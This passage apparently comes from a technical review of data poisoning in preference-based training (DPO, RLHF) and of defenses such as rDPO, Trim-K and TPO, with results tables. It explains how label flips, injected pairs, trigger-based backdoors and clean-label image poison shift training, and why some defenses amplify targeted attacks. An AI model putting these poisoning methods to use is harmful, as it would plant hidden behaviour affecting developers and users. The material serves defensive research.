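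Similarly, an attacker who injects new pairs needs a number that grows linearly with the size of the original dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* attributes this result to *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika et al., 2025). An injected pair also has less effect than a flip. A flip shifts the gradient by β*v*, while a new pair with the same two answers shifts it by only σ(−*d*) times as much, where *d* is the margin the attacker's target model gives the new pair. At a margin of 1.5, it takes between five and six injected pairs to match one flip (calculated).

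Some studies of other kinds of poisoning have reported that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough, however large the dataset. This is compatible with the linear bounds if the attacks have different goals. The linear bounds apply when honest data counteracts the attack. If the attacker wants new behaviour only on prompts with a trigger that no honest prompt contains, honest pairs may barely counteract it.

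In the log-linear model, such a target differs from the clean model only in a direction in which no honest pair has any features. Moving in that direction leaves every honest margin unchanged, so only the drift penalty opposes the move. With a fixed penalty and a loss summed over all pairs, as in the paper, the required number of poisoned pairs does not depend on the size of the dataset. It would again grow with the dataset if the developer averaged the loss and kept the penalty fixed. Ordinary DPO has no separate penalty of this kind, and three passes over the data use each poisoned pair three times, whether there are 40,000 honest pairs or 400,000.

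An attacker who only flips labels cannot use this route, because flips act only in directions that existing pairs occupy. The attacker has to edit prompts or inject pairs, as in the preference backdoors described earlier. Rando and Tramèr used the same dataset as Pathmanathan and colleagues, so the two studies do not show whether 212 poisoned pairs would still be enough in a much larger dataset. Until someone varies the size, developers should not assume that more clean data dilutes a backdoor.

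### A loss that corrects for random flips

The oldest of the tolerant losses considered here, rDPO, comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). It assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being wrong, independently of the others. If ℓ(*d*) is the ordinary DPO loss at margin *d*, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(d)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(d)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,d$$

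The second form follows because ℓ(−*d*) − ℓ(*d*) = *d*. The guarantee comes from averaging over the possible flips. The developer computes the loss at *d* if the label is right, which has probability 1 − ε, and at −*d* if it is wrong, which has probability ε. The terms in ℓ(−*d*) cancel, and the average is exactly the clean loss ℓ(*d*).

Flips chosen by an attacker break the assumption that flips are random. Under the corrected loss, the earlier derivation shows that each flip shifts the gradient by β*v*/(1 − 2ε), which at ε = 0.3 is two and a half times the shift in ordinary DPO (calculated). The stronger effect of the honest labels offsets this on average when flips are random, but the correction amplifies the attack when the flips all serve one purpose.

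Yang and colleagues, who derived the constant shift, compared rDPO with other defenses on 160,000 SHP pairs, of which 48,000 (30%) had flipped labels. They trained log-linear policies on features from a small frozen text encoder and gave rDPO the true flip rate. For each prompt, they took 100 candidate answers and measured the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean data and the policy under test. A divergence of zero means that the attack and the defense together left the policy's answer probabilities unchanged.

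Under random flips, rDPO reduced this distance from 0.041 to 0.010, the best result of any method. Under flips chosen to reach a target policy, it increased the distance from 0.289 to 1.079. On clean data, rDPO does no harm if the developer sets ε to zero, because it then becomes ordinary DPO. A developer who suspects an attack has to guess ε, and a high guess multiplies the effect of every flip the attacker chose.

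### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Trim-K, the defense that Yang and colleagues propose, does not assume that flips are random. It scores each pair by how much a flip would shift the gradient, using β‖*v*‖ as the score, and drops the *K* pairs with the highest scores, where *K* is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Either version can include a penalty for drifting from the starting weights.

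The guarantee covers every set of at most *K* flips, including sets chosen with knowledge of the defense. If *N* is the number of pairs and *h* the highest score left after trimming, the average gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

$$C+\frac{K\,h}{N-K}$$

where *C* is the change that trimming would cause on clean labels. If training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the weights can move, however long training lasts.

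The developer has no clean labels with which to measure *C*, so the paper bounds it using only the scores. The bound is (*Kh* + *S*)/*N*, where *S* is the sum of the *K* highest scores. But *K* flips can shift the average gradient of undefended DPO by at most *S*/*N*, which is smaller. The guarantee that a developer can compute is therefore never tighter than the one for undefended DPO (calculated). Yang and colleagues say that their bounds do not rank defenses, so the case for Trim-K depends on experiments.

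The comparison below also includes Dr.DPO, WDPO and KLDPO. Dr.DPO resembles a loss filter, but it gives high-loss pairs less weight instead of removing them. WDPO and KLDPO prepare the model for preferences that differ from those in its training data. WDPO penalises sensitivity to small changes in the inputs, and KLDPO gives extra weight to pairs with an above-average loss. In the no-flip column, the developer knows there are no flips and sets *K* or ε to zero.

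| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Flips towards a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with drift penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
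| Trim-K with drift penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with drift penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

No method did well in every column. Trim-K nearly undid the attack that flipped the highest-impact pairs, because it removed every flipped pair. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defense because it dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs. Dr.DPO has the same weakness as the loss filters it resembles. Once the model fits the flipped labels, the honest pairs that contradict them have a high loss, so Dr.DPO reduces their weight.

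WDPO and KLDPO kept the policy closest to the clean one under the targeted attack, but their distances hardly varied between columns. Even without an attack, they left the policy about 0.1 away from the clean one. The drift penalty has the same drawback. Trimming moves the policy less when the data is clean. When the developer wrongly assumed that clean data contained 48,000 flips, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

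A flip rate of 30% is a stress test, since most attacks on language models in the earlier sections used 5% or less. In further tests on 6,000 pairs each from SHP, Anthropic's collection and UltraFeedback, the researchers compared policies on two answers per prompt. When 5% of the labels in Anthropic's pairs were flipped towards a target, undefended DPO ended up 0.015 from the clean policy, while every method with a drift penalty ended up 0.039 away, so the penalty did more harm than the attack. With 30% flipped, the distance was 0.120 without a defense, 0.072 with the penalty alone and 0.071 with Trim-K added, so nearly all the benefit came from the penalty.

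None of these tests trained a language model. The closest was a small neural network with eight hidden units on top of frozen features. With 30% of the labels flipped, its distance was 0.213 without a defense, 0.141 with the penalty alone, and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K.

### Limiting how confident the model becomes

Distributionally robust training minimises the loss under the worst conditions within a set range instead of the average loss on the training data. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies this at three levels. It gives more weight to groups of users or topics with a high loss, shifts each prompt's embedding slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and assumes that an adversary can flip each label with probability up to ρ.

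The adversary in the last step gains only by flipping pairs with a positive margin, so the worst-case loss is

$$\ell(d)+\rho\,\max(d,0)$$

For positive margins, this is the same as label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues used against natural labelling errors. Plain DPO keeps pushing each margin up, but this loss is lowest at *d* = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.05, training stops raising the margin at 2.94, where the model gives the label a probability of 95%.

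TPO's extra term has the opposite sign from rDPO's, so it penalises large margins, which rDPO rewards to make up for labels that random flips have cancelled out. This limits how strongly a flipped pair can affect training, but the pair still pushes the model in the wrong direction. A backdoored model could still learn to prefer the harmful answer with 95% confidence on triggered prompts.

The convergence guarantee is that the trained weights approach the best weights for the worst-case objective as the data grows. The error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data (calculated). The guarantee does not limit the damage from a given number of flips.

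Jian and Yang poisoned preference data for Llama 3.2 1B by flipping either random pairs or the pairs with the largest margins under a reward model, and plotted accuracy on clean test pairs. rDPO was best against random flips. Against large-margin flips, Dr.DPO did well at low poisoning rates and TPO was best at higher ones. TPO therefore helps most against the flips that a filter with a clean reference should catch most easily.

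On clean data, whether TPO lowers accuracy depends on which of its parts are active. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 86.9% accuracy with DPO, 85.6% with only the label-level part of TPO and 87.0% with all three parts. The full method also raised accuracy on the worst group from 77.8% to 85.1%. Results on general benchmarks were mixed, but the differences were mostly small. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 75.4 to 79.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, while Llama 3.2 3B fell from 21.4 to 20.1 on hard mathematics problems with one setting of ρ.

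### Learning from live comparisons

All these methods work with a fixed dataset. In online RLHF, the learner requests new comparisons as it trains, so an attacker has to tamper with the answers as they arrive. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues) studies an attacker who can intercept and change them. The attacker leaves comparisons alone when they concern the target behaviour and falsifies the others so that every other behaviour looks worthless. This can take few changes, because once the learner has learned the false rewards, it mostly repeats the target behaviour, which leaves few answers to falsify.

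The defense raises the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many comparisons the attacker could have changed. The learner therefore keeps trying options that look bad only because of tampering, and gathers more evidence about them. The paper proves that the defense is robust to any attacker whose total changes stay within a known limit, and supports the proof with simulations. Without an attack, the algorithm behaves like the standard one, so it performs no worse on clean data.

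The analysis assumes that the learner can keep collecting comparisons about the same behaviour. A developer who runs DPO on a downloaded dataset cannot do that. Online training with a large pool of annotators comes closer to meeting this assumption, provided the developer can estimate how many answers an attacker could control.

### Filtering first

Trim-K with a drift penalty combines a filter with a change to the training, and it did better than either part alone under the targeted attack. But what its filter removes does not depend on whether a label looks wrong. None of the experiments described here filtered the data with a reference reward model before training with rDPO or TPO, which would test more directly whether training can tolerate the flips that a margin filter misses.

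Such a combination would need care, because filtering changes the rate and distribution of errors. In the earlier example, a reference with 73% accuracy reduced random flips from 5% to 1.9%. A developer who then ran rDPO with ε = 0.05 would correct too much. The remaining flips would also not be random, since they would all be on pairs where the reference agreed with the wrong label. rDPO's guarantee, unlike Trim-K's, requires the same error rate on every pair. A developer using Trim-K could lower *K* after filtering, but only with a reliable estimate of how many flips the filter had missed.

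### Correct labels leave nothing to tolerate

Flip budgets and label-error rates do not apply to clean-label poison. In BadReward and DPOison-VL, the attacker changes the images and every label is correct, so there are no flips. A developer who knew this would set *K* or ε to zero, and Trim-K and rDPO would become ordinary DPO. The methods are not designed to help at higher values either, because both guarantees measure the distance from a model trained on the same pairs with honest labels, which in this case is the poisoned model.

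TPO's small changes to the prompt embeddings might interfere with altered pixels when the prompt includes an image, but its experiments used text. The guarantee for Ghitu and Wicker's voting scheme depends on the number of changed pairs, not the number of wrong labels, so it also covers clean-label poison, but only for a handful of pairs.
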